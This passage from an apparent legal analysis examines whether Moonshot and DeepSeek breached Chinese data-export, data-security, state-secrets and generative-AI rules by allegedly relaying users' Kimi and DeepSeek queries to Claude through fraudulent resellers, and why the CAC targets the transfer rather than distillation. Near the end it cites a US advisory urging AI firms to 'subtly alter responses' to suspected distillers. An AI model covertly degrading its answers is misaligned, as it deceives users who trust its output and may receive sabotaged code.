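PIPL has lighter rules for suppliers that work only on a company's instructions, such as a firm that hosts its servers. The company must sign an agreement with the supplier covering the purpose, duration and method of the work, and must supervise the work. The supplier may not subcontract the work without the company's permission.

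Anthropic doesn't fit this description because it sets its own rules for keeping and reviewing conversations and took no instructions from Moonshot, which it bars as a customer. The reseller could have been such a supplier if it had signed the necessary agreement, but Moonshot would still have had to account for Anthropic receiving the data.

Moonshot might argue that it didn't need consent because it had to relay questions to fulfil its contract with users. PIPL generally doesn't require consent when a company relies on a contract, but its article on exports requires separate consent and doesn't mention that exception. If the exception applies, Moonshot would still have to show that relaying was necessary. That would be hard because it sells access to its own model, although a severe shortage of computing power would help its case.

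Before exporting personal information, a company must also assess whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how it could affect people, and whether the safeguards match the risk. The company must keep the impact assessment report for at least three years, so Moonshot should still have one for any export it made in May 2026. Investigators can ask to see it without first working out how many people the transfer affected.

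### The three export routes

PIPL provides three main routes for sending personal information abroad:

- **Security assessment:** The CAC reviews the proposed transfer. The company first carries out its own risk assessment, which under the CAC's 2022 assessment measures covers the amount and sensitivity of the data, the foreign recipient's commitments and its ability to protect the data. An approval lasts three years.
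- **Standard contract:** The company and the foreign recipient sign a contract written by the CAC, and the company files it with the regulator.
- **Certification:** A specialised body certifies the company's protection of personal information under CAC rules.

The second route can be fairly routine. For example, the American biotechnology company 10x Genomics reproduces the CAC's text in Chinese and English in its *Standard Contract for Cross-Border Transfer of Personal Information* (2026) and links the contract to its cloud and sales terms.

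Moonshot probably could not have used the contract route to send questions to Claude. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned customers, so it would not have signed a contract, and a reseller using fraudulent accounts would have been reluctant to sign one that would be filed with a regulator.

### When a company needs one of them

The CAC set the current thresholds on 22 March 2024 in the *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated by Hao, 2024). The thresholds are based on the number of people whose information a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year.

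| Information sent abroad | Number of people since 1 January | Route required |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | Fewer than 100,000 | None |
| Non-sensitive | 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive | 1 million or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive | 1 to 9,999 | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive | 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

Under PIPL, personal information is sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. Examples include medical, biometric and financial account information, and "individual location tracking" (*Translation*, Creemers and Webster's 2021 English version of the law). All personal information about children under 14 is sensitive too.

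Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as designated power or banking networks, need an assessment no matter how few people's information they send abroad, unless an exemption applies. Nobody has reported that Moonshot or DeepSeek has this status. Important data, a separate legal category, also requires an assessment.

The stricter 2022 rules required any company handling the personal information of more than a million people to get an assessment before exporting any of it. A chatbot company with several million users would therefore have needed the CAC's approval to send even one user's details abroad. Under the 2024 rules, the requirement depends on how many people's information the company exports, instead of how many people's it holds.

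The thresholds appear unchanged since then. Separate measures on certification took effect in January 2026, but the 2024 provisions prevail where the two conflict, according to Asia Growth Partners' *Cross-Border Data Flows Provisions*.

### The exemptions

The 2024 provisions also exempt some transfers from all three routes. The CAC designed most of these exemptions for ordinary international business, and they are a poor fit for a chatbot user's question that is relayed abroad.

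| Exemption | Typical example | Could it cover a question relayed to Claude? |
|---|---|---|
| Business or academic data with no personal information or important data | Factory production figures | Possibly, if the question contained neither |
| Transfer needed for a contract with the person | Booking a hotel abroad | Only if the company really needed Claude to provide its service |
| Employee data needed for cross-border staff management | A multinational's staff records | No |
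| Emergency threatening life, health or property | Sending medical details to a foreign hospital | Very rarely |
| Fewer than 100,000 people's non-sensitive information | A small company's customer contacts | Yes, while the yearly total stays below the limit |
| Foreign data processed in China and sent out again | Outsourced data processing | Possibly, for foreign users |
| Data outside a free trade zone's restricted list | A company operating in such a zone | Only if the company qualifies under that zone's rules |

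The contract exemption would help Moonshot most, because it can cover sensitive information and any number of people. But the CAC's examples include foreign shopping, payments, flights and visas, which can't work unless someone abroad receives the customer's details. Moonshot can answer a Kimi user in Shanghai without sending details abroad, because it can run the model in China.

The exemption also requires the person whose information goes abroad to be a party to the contract. The programmer in the bank example has a contract with Moonshot, but the bank customers whose records are in the file do not.

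An exempt company avoids only the assessment, standard contract or certification. It still has to give notice, obtain any consent that PIPL requires and carry out an impact assessment. Moonshot could therefore have broken the law even if it stayed below every threshold in the table.

### Counting the people in 300,000 requests

The 100,000 threshold is based on the number of people, and one person can send many requests. Anthropic's count of almost 300,000 relayed Moonshot requests in ten days therefore does not show that Moonshot passed it.

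The total would come from about 100,000 users if each sent three requests, but only about 10,000 if the requests came mainly from coding tasks and each user sent 30. Some of those users might not count, because Moonshot could have removed account names before forwarding the requests, and a question about a sorting algorithm may then identify nobody. But Moonshot evidently did not remove everything sensitive, since Anthropic says it received working passwords and surveillance data.

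The ten days are also only part of the year. If Moonshot had relayed questions at the same rate throughout May, June and July, it would have sent about 2.8 million requests. At 30 requests per user, that would be roughly 92,000 users, counting each user once. At ten requests per user, it would be about 276,000, and Moonshot would need a standard contract or certification. Anthropic does not say that the relaying continued at this rate, so these figures show only how much the result depends on the number of requests per user.

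People named in uploaded files make the count harder. A hospital administrator might upload a spreadsheet of 500 patients and ask Kimi to sort them by diagnosis. If 20 administrators did this, each with different patients, and Moonshot relayed the spreadsheets abroad, it would have exported 10,000 people's medical information, which is enough to require a security assessment.

Under Moonshot's privacy policy, users are responsible for having permission to upload other people's information. The administrator may well have broken that rule. But even a careful administrator would not have known that the records would go on to an American company, and so could only have asked the patients to agree to the use of Kimi.

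The exemption for small volumes does not cover the person on the Chengdu cameras, because a record of someone's movements across a city is sensitive information. The Chinese law firm Han Kun confirms that a company sending sensitive information abroad needs a contract or certification even when the information concerns fewer than 10,000 people. If Anthropic's account is right and no other exemption applies, Moonshot needed one of the two to send this person's information.

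Moonshot would also have needed a legal basis for sending the recordings abroad. The person under surveillance had probably never agreed to anything in Kimi, and had no contract with Moonshot that could justify the transfer. Software can forward a request without anyone reading it, so Moonshot's staff may not have known what was in the file, but PIPL's export rules contain no exception for that.

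The bank programmer's file would raise the same problem if it contained even one real customer's account details, as would the police tool if the engineers had tested it with records of real people's movements. PIPL separately requires government bodies to store in mainland China the personal information they handle, and to have a security assessment before sending it abroad, however few people it concerns. A police force could therefore have its own compliance problem if its records reached Claude, even if it had never intended to export them.

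### What the CAC would need to find out

Anthropic's figures cannot settle which threshold Moonshot crossed, if any. For DeepSeek there is even less to go on, because Anthropic gives no number of relayed requests. The CAC would need to establish several facts about each company:

- **People:** how many different people's information it sent abroad since 1 January, including people named in users' files
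- **Sensitivity:** whether any of it was sensitive, and how many people that part concerned
- **Recipients:** who received it first, where they were, and what agreement they had with the company
- **Consent:** what users had seen and accepted at the time
- **Preparation:** whether the company had carried out an impact assessment
- **Origin:** which information came from users outside China

Companies apply for security assessments and file standard contracts through an online system run by the CAC, according to Han Kun. The regulator should therefore be able to check easily whether Moonshot or DeepSeek submitted anything. Counting the people affected would take much longer. Investigators would have to identify the relayed requests in the companies' logs, search the attached files for names, ID numbers and other personal details, and then remove duplicates.

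If the companies no longer have those files, Anthropic may hold the only complete copies. The CAC could then struggle to count the affected people without Anthropic's help.

### Who exported the data?

The reseller's accounts appear to be in Singapore and Japan, which doesn't help Moonshot because both countries are outside China. If Moonshot's servers sent personal information directly to a reseller in Singapore, that was already an export, even if the reseller had never forwarded it to the United States.

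However, the reseller could have been a company in Shenzhen. The CAC's standard contract defines the overseas recipient as an organisation or individual outside China that receives personal information from the company exporting it. In that case, Moonshot could argue that it gave the data only to another Chinese company, and that the reseller exported it.

That argument would be weak if Moonshot had deliberately bought access to Claude. Moonshot would have known that the questions had to reach Anthropic's model, and the reseller would have been sending them on Moonshot's behalf. Even if the CAC treated the reseller as the exporter, Moonshot would have needed separate consent to give personal information to another independent company in China. If the reseller was only a supplier acting on Moonshot's instructions, Moonshot would remain responsible for the export.

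If a contractor had secretly sent Kimi users' questions to Claude, it would have gone beyond Moonshot's instructions. The CAC might then blame the contractor for the export and ask whether Moonshot had supervised it properly.

Any later deletion by Anthropic would not undo the export, because PIPL treats sending information and storing it as separate acts.

PIPL also bars companies from giving personal information stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Relaying that information to Anthropic gets around this protection in practice, since an American court could seek it from Anthropic instead.

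### Could the privacy policies count as consent?

Moonshot and DeepSeek both ask users to accept general terms about sharing data with service providers. Those terms are probably too vague for acceptance to count as separate consent to an export. PIPL requires a company to identify the foreign recipient and explain what the recipient will do with the data, and the phrase "technical service providers" does not identify Anthropic or explain how it would use the data.

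Moonshot AI promises in its current privacy policy that, without users' separate consent, it "will not provide any of your personal information outside China". It also promises to follow the relevant national laws. Moonshot would have difficulty arguing that a general sharing clause elsewhere in the policy allowed it to send that information abroad without such consent.

The policy also states that anyone who starts using Kimi has accepted all its terms. That may be enough for ordinary contract terms, but agreeing to everything at once is hard to call separate consent to a foreign transfer. Moonshot's own wording implies that it still has to obtain separate consent.

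A broader clause in the main user agreement would not easily override the promise either, because Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) makes the privacy policy one of several specific agreements that supplement the general terms.

Both documents took effect in August, so the CAC would need the versions that applied from May to July, along with any pop-up notices that users saw. If the earlier policy contained the same promise, relaying personal information to Claude without separate consent would have broken Moonshot's own terms and probably PIPL. If Moonshot added the promise in August, the CAC might ask why.

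Moonshot AI also publishes a list of official filings for the models and algorithms used in Kimi. Its *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026) gives users' right to know as one reason for the list. Moonshot updated the list on 20 July, during the period covered by Anthropic's count, so investigators could compare it with the models then answering users.

DeepSeek last updated its English privacy policy on 10 February, so that version was already in place in July. In it, DeepSeek makes no promise as clear as Moonshot's. It says it will use "appropriate safeguards" for international transfers where the law requires them, and it does not name a foreign AI company as a recipient. Chinese customers may have accepted a Chinese version with different wording, and that version would matter more to the CAC.

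DeepSeek also tells users not to enter sensitive information, such as health details or precise locations, and could argue that a customer who uploaded such information ignored the warning. But the warning does not ask anyone to agree to an export, and it does not protect people whose details were in someone else's file. It is also hard for programmers to follow when a coding harness opens files for them.

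### Users outside China

A programmer in Berlin who uses Kimi can also have rights under PIPL. The Chinese text of the law covers the handling of anyone's personal information within China, although English translations can give the impression that it protects only people in the country. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, which the State Council issued to implement PIPL and other data laws, also apply to data processing in China. If Moonshot processed the programmer's data on a server in Beijing, PIPL applied to that processing, and European privacy law could apply as well.

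The 2024 provisions are more lenient about sending such data back out of China. A company does not need an assessment, contract or certification to send out personal information that it collected abroad and brought to China for processing, as long as it added no personal information or important data from China during the processing.

The exemption suits outsourcing businesses. A French retailer might send its French customers' orders to a firm in Dalian, which corrects the addresses and returns the file. Requiring the firm to get the CAC's approval to return the retailer's own data would make little sense. The data doesn't have to go back to the country it came from, so the exemption could also apply when a German user's question goes through China to the United States.

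It is less certain that a chatbot company collects a foreign user's question abroad. The programmer types it in Berlin, but Moonshot or DeepSeek may first receive and record it on a server in China. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, distinguishes this direct collection from a transfer. In its December 2025 policy, DeepSeek allowed for both possibilities but also said that it collected users' data directly in China. The CAC could use that statement to argue that the exemption does not apply.

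The exemption fits better when a question comes through a foreign routing service, because the service collects it in Europe before Moonshot receives it. If the CAC accepts that this data is exempt, it would probably not count those users towards the thresholds. Moonshot's total could then be much lower than the number of people whose questions it relayed.

Moonshot would still have to tell its foreign users, like those in China, that their Kimi questions were going to Anthropic and, where PIPL requires it, get their consent.

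## When does a chatbot query count as important data or a state secret?

A query counts as important data if its leak could directly endanger national security, the economy or public safety. In practice, a company may not have to treat it as important data until a Chinese authority has listed that kind of data or told the company about it. A query counts as a state secret if it contains information that an authorised body has classified. Neither category requires the query to identify anyone, so both can cover code, passwords and pictures of a military gate.

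### How the Data Security Law grades data

The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina translation, 2021) requires the authorities to grade data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that leaking, altering or misusing it would cause.

An electricity company might hold data of all three grades. Its canteen menus are ordinary data, the grade for anything the authorities have not singled out. A detailed map of a province's substations might be important data. Its plans for keeping the national grid running in a war might be core data, the highest grade, which concerns national security, the "lifelines of the national economy", people's livelihoods or major public interests. Core data has its own, stricter rules.

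Each ministry and region draws up its own list of important data, and a national coordinating body oversees the lists. The same file could therefore concern both a ministry in Beijing and the government of Sichuan, the province that contains Chengdu.

The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, define important data more fully. Sabio (2024), in *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, translates the definition as data from a specific field, group or region, or of a certain precision and scale, that may "directly endanger" national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaks. Precision and scale matter for a chatbot because a year of sharp pictures from 300 cameras may be harmful even if one blurred picture of a street is not.

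A company must pass a CAC security assessment before it sends important data abroad, however little it sends. The exemptions for contracts, staff records, emergencies and small volumes of personal information do not cover important data, according to Hao's translation of the CAC's 2024 provisions.

The company must also assess the risks before giving important data to another organisation, even one in China. It has to consider whether the recipient is honest and obeys the law, which would be hard to show for a reseller that uses false identities and stolen payment cards. It must agree with the recipient on how the data may be used, and keep a record of the transfer for at least three years.

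### Could the 2024 relief help the companies?

A company can't seek approval to export important data if it doesn't know it has any. The CAC eased this problem in March 2024 by not requiring an assessment unless an authority has told the company that its data is important or has publicly listed it as important. Companies must still identify and declare important data. *Key Takeaways and Enterprise Compliance Tips*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Lifang & Partners, advises them to check the published lists and an appendix on identifying important data in the national standard GB/T 43697-2024.

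Unless a published list covered the material, Moonshot and DeepSeek could both say in their defence that nobody had warned them that a programmer's question or a camera archive was important data.

The 2025 regulations weaken the defence. In Sabio's translation, the relief applies when a company has identified and declared its data and no authority has then confirmed it as important. On a strict reading, this would not help a company that forwarded its users' questions without checking them. The CAC's 2024 wording would suit Moonshot better because it does not explicitly require companies to declare their data, but the 2025 regulations come from the State Council and rank above it.

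It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. Suppose a ministry had told a state-owned enterprise, but not Moonshot, that the enterprise's network designs were important data, and an engineer then pasted them into Kimi. Neither set of rules settles whether the notice to the enterprise is enough to require Moonshot to seek an assessment.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, changes little here. According to CSET's translation, it applies to building, operating and using networks in China and governs exports of important data by operators of critical information infrastructure. Its new article on AI supports basic research and key technologies such as algorithms, according to Asia Growth Partners, but does not help decide whether a relayed question was important data.

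### Who decides what is a state secret?

State secrets fall under a separate law, which China revised in February 2024. LexisNexis' translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines them as matters that vitally affect national security and interests, are identified by legal procedures, and may be known only to a limited number of people for a given period. They can concern defence, diplomacy, the economy, science, state security work or criminal investigations. Ross's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original, broad definition.

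The organisation that produces the information normally classifies it. A staff member proposes one of three levels, and the organisation's head or a delegate approves it. Central and provincial bodies can use all three levels, while those of larger cities can use the lower two. Bodies with this power must mark classified electronic files. Under rules in force since September 2024, they must also keep a list of their state secrets, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

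The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, decides what counts as a military secret. Under the Data Security Law, it also makes the rules for protecting military data.

The national secrecy administration or one of its provincial offices decides whether something is secret when people disagree or when a suspected leak is being investigated. So even if the CAC had the whole Chengdu archive, it could still need another agency to determine whether the archive contained state secrets.

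The law forbids sending state secrets over the internet without the protection that state rules require, and storing or processing them on systems not meant for classified material. An official who pastes a classified memo into an ordinary public chatbot would normally break both rules, even if Kimi itself answers and the memo never leaves Beijing.

The secrecy administration, rather than the CAC, enforces this law. Its officials can question people, read files and secure equipment as evidence, and they must refer suspected crimes to the supervisory or judicial authorities. The police and state security agencies can also act against internet companies that fail to report leaks or help investigators.

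The Information reported an investigation by the CAC. The CAC's involvement fits a case about data exports better than one about state secrets, but it doesn't rule out a separate secrecy investigation, which the authorities might have good reason to keep quiet.

The law uses the term "work secret" for government information that would do some harm if it leaked but is not a state secret. It leaves the details to separate rules. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the category applies mainly to government staff. If so, it matters more to an official who typed a work secret into Kimi than to Moonshot.

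### The cameras near PLA sites

The Chengdu archive combined military locations with one person's movements. Whether it was a state secret depends on decisions that outsiders cannot see.

A single picture from a camera facing the street outside a military base is unlikely to be a secret, because anyone walking past can see the same street. The law requires extra precautions around classified military sites, but that doesn't make every picture of the area secret.

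Footage from hundreds of cameras could have been secret, because the law recognises that harmless pieces of data can become secret when someone combines them. An archive that follows one person past several defence institutes shows this risk. The surveillance itself could also have been secret, whatever the pictures showed, if it was part of a classified military or state security operation.

The archive is a strong candidate for important data because of its scale and the sites it covers. But its classification may depend on the lists of the authority responsible for the cameras, and Anthropic doesn't say who ran them. If they belonged to the PLA, military rules would probably apply to the user's conduct, but the CAC could still ask Moonshot why it sent the data abroad.

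### The police case-management system

The Data Security Law bars contractors who build or maintain a government system from giving government data to others without authorisation, whether or not the data has been listed or classified. If the engineers worked for a contractor and put real police records into DeepSeek without permission, they probably broke this rule as soon as DeepSeek received the records. The later transfer to Claude would have made the damage worse.

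If the engineers worked for the police force itself, it had its own duty to keep personal information and other confidential data from leaking.

The answer is less clear if Claude received only code and fictitious test records. Police forces can, within the limits of their authority, classify information about criminal investigations, which could include the code. If nobody had classified the code, it could still be a work secret.

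Whether the material was also important data depends on the police authorities' lists and on how much of it was real. A dozen invented ID numbers would endanger nobody, but a copy of a city's movement records could expose witnesses, undercover officers and millions of other residents.

### The state company's credentials

A password's importance depends on what it gives access to. A leaked login for a canteen booking system would do little harm, but one for the software that controls a gas pipeline might let an outsider cut off a city's supply.

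Anthropic does not describe the systems that the engineer's credentials gave access to. The leak clearly put several companies at risk, but it is unclear which ministry's list would apply. Several lists could be relevant to a single Kimi session.

The definition also leaves room for Moonshot to argue that a leaked password does not "directly" endanger anything until someone uses it, and for the CAC to reply that a working password to a pipeline's controls removes the main obstacle to an attack.

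The credentials are less likely to have been state secrets. A state-owned enterprise can hold classified information, but someone would have had to classify these logins or the system they protected. In that case, the engineer should not have used a public chatbot for that work.

The Russian credentials that allegedly passed through DeepSeek may be relevant because Chinese state secrets can include matters that China has promised another country to keep confidential. Russian defence information could qualify if China had made such a promise, but Anthropic's account contains no sign of one.

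### Is the user responsible, or the company?

Both can be responsible, for different acts. The user put protected information into a commercial chatbot, and the company allegedly sent it abroad.

With state secrets, the user commits the breach by uploading the material, whatever the company does with it afterwards. An official who uploaded a classified file could say they expected it to stay in China, which might make the offence look less serious but would not excuse it.

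Moonshot's position depends more on what it knew. If internet companies discover that something published online may leak state secrets, the secrets law requires them to stop transmitting it, keep the records and report to the authorities. A private question to a chatbot is not obviously "published", and Moonshot may not have known what it contained. The implementing rules also require internet companies to have emergency plans for leaks, according to China's State Council.

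Anthropic described the material publicly on 10 September. After that, Moonshot and DeepSeek could no longer claim they didn't know about it, and both had reason to search their records for these sessions, preserve them and report anything that might be secret.

The user's employer should have identified any important data and controlled who received it. But a company that decides for itself why and how to use data has its own duties under the 2025 regulations. If Moonshot chose to send a customer's file to Claude, it made such a decision and could not pass all the blame to the customer. The engineer at the state-owned enterprise may have broken the employer's rules by using Kimi, but did not choose to send the code to an American company.

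Companies must also deal with data-security incidents promptly, tell the affected users and report to the authorities. If the relaying counts as an incident, these duties apply even to data that nobody has listed as important.

### What the generative AI rules require

China has had specific rules for chatbots since August 2023, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those accessed through an API. The rules therefore cover Kimi's chat users and DeepSeek's coding customers in China, but not users elsewhere, such as a programmer in Berlin.

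Providers must keep users' input confidential and "must not illegally provide" it to others. This duty covers all input, so it can protect the state-owned enterprise's code and the technology company's AI plans even if neither contains personal information or important data.

The word "illegally" limits the rule. A chatbot company can, for example, lawfully pass users' questions to a supplier that works on its instructions. To show that relaying a question to Claude was illegal, the CAC would probably have to point to another breach, such as failing to get consent, exporting data without an assessment or breaking a duty of confidentiality. Such a breach is easiest to show for personal information and hardest for ordinary business code.

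Under a national standard in force since November 2025, providers should have records of users' authorisation before they train on what users typed (CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2026). They must also let users opt out, for example through a setting no more than four clicks from the main screen. If Moonshot or DeepSeek trained on relayed conversations, as Anthropic alleges, investigators could ask for the authorisation records.

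DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with Alibaba and MiniMax, so it could hardly claim not to know about these requirements. But the standard is a recommended one, and CSET doubts that the stricter parts are enforceable when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### Is it illegal to answer with an unregistered foreign model?

It may well be, although the Interim Measures contain no explicit ban. They require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment, file their algorithms with the authorities, and update the filing when necessary. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Claude is very unlikely to have gone through this process.

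Moonshot could argue that the service is Kimi, which is registered. The CAC could answer that it approved Kimi based on the models Moonshot had disclosed. If Claude was writing some of the answers, the customers who received them were using a different product from the one the CAC had assessed.

The Interim Measures also require companies to use foundation models from lawful sources. Access through fraudulent accounts would be hard to call lawful, but the requirement is in an article about training and may not apply to a company that only uses a model to answer questions.

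A February 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), contains a more direct ban. It bars companies from serving the public with another developer's foundation model unless that model is registered, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. If the rule still applies, relaying a Chinese user's question to Claude breaches it even if the question isn't sensitive.

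The document is not a law, however, and the model safety requirements in the 2025 national standard based on it do not include the ban. The CAC may have relaxed the rule, or it may still apply it when deciding whether to register a service. Without a published decision, it is hard to know which.

The standard, which DeepSeek helped to write, does require providers to tell users which models a service uses. A chatbot company must put a summary somewhere easy to find, such as its website's homepage or the service agreement, and a company that sells API access must put it in the documentation. DeepSeek's documentation told programmers that their requests would go to its own models, so if DeepSeek sent some of those requests to Claude without saying so, it failed to meet the standard.

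## Why is China examining the data transfer and not the copying of Claude?

The CAC has not explained its choice, but there are plausible legal and political reasons for it. The CAC enforces China's detailed rules on sending data abroad, while no Chinese law appears to forbid distilling a foreign model. China's Ministry of Commerce has also defended distillation against American accusations since July, so a Chinese penalty for it would undercut the ministry.

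### The July dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3's abilities set off a fall in US technology shares, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. DW reported that he said Moonshot had an elaborate internal system for distilling American models and switched between ways of accessing them to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had probably trained its models on them in Thailand.

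Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned on X that covert distillation on an industrial scale could lead to financial sanctions or a place on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to foreign organisations on that list. If Moonshot were listed, it could lose access to American chips, software and cloud services. The United States added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to the list in 2019.

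The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reported that China had rejected the claims by 24 July. The Commerce Ministry issued the first direct government response three days later, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry said the American accusation had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. It cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

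CSET points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also calling distillation widespread in both countries. The ministry argued, in part, that Chinese models had come out too soon after the leading American ones for copying to explain them. A short interval limits how much of another model's output a developer can collect, but the developer can still add that output late in training, when its own model is mostly built.

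The comparison with American companies also leaves out whether the model's maker gave permission. Moonshot publishes K3's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude. An American developer that trains on a Chinese open model's answers may have the maker's permission.

### What the American agencies said on 8 September

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the next accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI (Zhipu) and the Shanghai developer StepFun of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and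 repeated the charge that Moonshot had used Fable's output to train K3. Anthropic's accusations two days later did not include StepFun.

The agencies also said the companies had likely acted with "Chinese government awareness". They make this judgment in the advisory's summary and in its section on attribution, but they give no evidence for it in either place and don't name any officials. A government can also know that companies are distilling foreign models without having told them to, and officials who knew about the distillation may not have known that customers' files were going to Claude too.

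Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025. It could have used the newer models for later updates of V3, but not within the period the agencies give. The error doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's details.

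### How the ministries replied

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the charges on 9 September and said that China and the United States, as major AI powers, should cooperate more, according to Sputnik.

The Commerce Ministry gave a much longer answer, which Chinese news sites carried on 10 September. It again called the accusation baseless in fact and law, but focused more on defending distillation itself. It called the technique neutral and a common way for models to learn from each other, and said distillation could help developing countries catch up. The ministry also said American companies had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports, but it did not name any company or report.

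The ministry also attacked the terms that Chinese developers had allegedly broken. It accused some American AI companies of abusing their market position by putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. It called these restrictions *bawang tiaokuan* ("overlord clauses"), a common Chinese expression for unfair terms imposed by the stronger party. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers is one such restriction. If a Chinese regulator punished Moonshot for evading the ban, it would be enforcing a rule that another part of the government had just denounced.

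The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for holding back Chinese AI companies. It issued this reply before Anthropic made its allegation about customers' data, but Caixin put the ministry's rejection directly under the headline of its article about that allegation, so readers could easily mistake it for a response.

### Does Chinese law forbid distilling a foreign model?

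No Chinese law or regulation appears to mention distilling another company's model. Some general rules could still apply to how a developer obtained the model's answers.

The Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for chatbots, require developers to train on data from lawful sources and to respect other people's intellectual property. The CAC enforces these rules, so it has a possible basis for examining the copying. It could argue that answers obtained through false identities and stolen payment cards do not come from a lawful source. But it would first have to decide what made the source unlawful, and it would be awkward for a Chinese regulator to cite a breach of Anthropic's regional restrictions.

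China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, comes closer to covering the copying. It forbids a business to use fraud or get around technical protections to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Anthropic alleges both fraud and evasion of its protections. A Chinese court would still have to decide whether Claude's replies count as data that Anthropic holds, since Claude wrote them at the questioner's request. Moonshot might also argue that Anthropic, which refuses to sell Claude in China, had no Chinese business to harm. Market regulators, rather than the CAC, enforce this law.

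Anthropic could also sue for breach of its terms, but that would be a private claim, and the CAC has no role in bringing it.

A data-export case avoids these problems. If Moonshot sent a hospital's patient list to a reseller in Singapore without taking the steps PIPL requires, the CAC can prove a breach from the list, the transfer records and the lack of consent. It doesn't have to decide who owns Claude's replies, or whether Moonshot trained on them.

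### What best explains the regulator's focus?

China is examining the data transfer partly because the CAC is responsible for handling reports of Chinese users' data going abroad, but mostly not complaints about copying a foreign product. But this would also have been a reason to pursue Xiaomi, which allegedly sent its users' conversations to Claude.

Leaving the copying alone also lets the CAC avoid a conflict with the Commerce Ministry. If it fined Moonshot for distilling Claude, American officials could cite the decision to support sanctions. A Chinese ban on distillation would also slow the country's AI companies, to the benefit of a foreign competitor. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes the ability to develop competitive models at much lower cost as a key advantage of Chinese companies, and reports that American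 defences against distillation have already slowed some of them. These reasons don't explain why the CAC opened an inquiry at all, since it could have protected the companies and the ministry's position by ignoring Anthropic's report.

The security risk better explains China's focus on the data transfer. A leaked working password to a state-owned company's system is dangerous whether a Chinese auditor or an American competitor finds it. Police and military data add to the concern. This fits Jing Yang's account of why the CAC singled out DeepSeek and Moonshot, and it could explain why Xiaomi did not get similar attention.

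The American advisory gives China another reason to worry about relaying. It advises AI companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts to make them less useful for training. An American company that followed this advice could not easily avoid altering its answers to customers' questions sent through the same fraudulent accounts. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned enterprise might then install deliberately degraded code, believing that Kimi had written it. There is no evidence that Anthropic altered its replies to relayed questions in this way.

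Security therefore seems to best explain why the CAC acted and why it chose these companies. The law and the ministry's position seem to best explain why it left the copying alone. The security explanation depends heavily on Yang's reporting.

The CAC may find it hard to examine the data transfer without also examining the copying. Moonshot allegedly used the same exchanges with Claude to answer customers and to train its models. If investigators find that it sent customers' questions to Claude and stored the replies in a training database, they will have evidence for both of Anthropic's accusations. The CAC could still issue a public decision that doesn't name Claude or mention training, and say only that the company sent users' data to an overseas service without permission.

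### Does the investigation confirm Anthropic's account?

China's investigation of its own leading AI companies does not show that Anthropic was right. A regulator investigates partly because it does not yet know what happened, and the CAC can summon a company over a security risk without having established a violation. The alleged risk here was too serious to leave unchecked. If officials had ignored the report and the passwords had turned out to be real, they would have had to explain why they did not act.

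News of the investigation adds little evidence that the relaying allegation is true. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the allegation was 70% likely to be true. If the CAC would investigate 90% of true allegations of this kind, and 60% of false ones because of the military connection, the news should raise that estimate only to about 78%. These numbers are invented, but the increase will be small whenever a regulator has good reason to investigate false allegations too.

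According to Yang, the CAC chose DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, so the choice adds little evidence beyond what Anthropic had already reported. It would have been substantial independent evidence if the CAC had chosen them after comparing all seven companies' server logs.

The reported visits suggest that officials considered the allegations plausible enough to question executives and staff in person, and that the first meetings had not settled the matter. The companies may have admitted something or given unconvincing answers, or it may be impossible to prove in a single meeting that no customer's question ever left the country.

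The investigation also casts some doubt on the American claim about what Beijing knew, at least about customers' data. Officials reportedly questioned staff to find out how serious the leak was, which they would have needed to do less if the government had known about the relaying all along. Other parts of the government could still have known about the distillation.

### Whose interests did Anthropic's disclosure serve?

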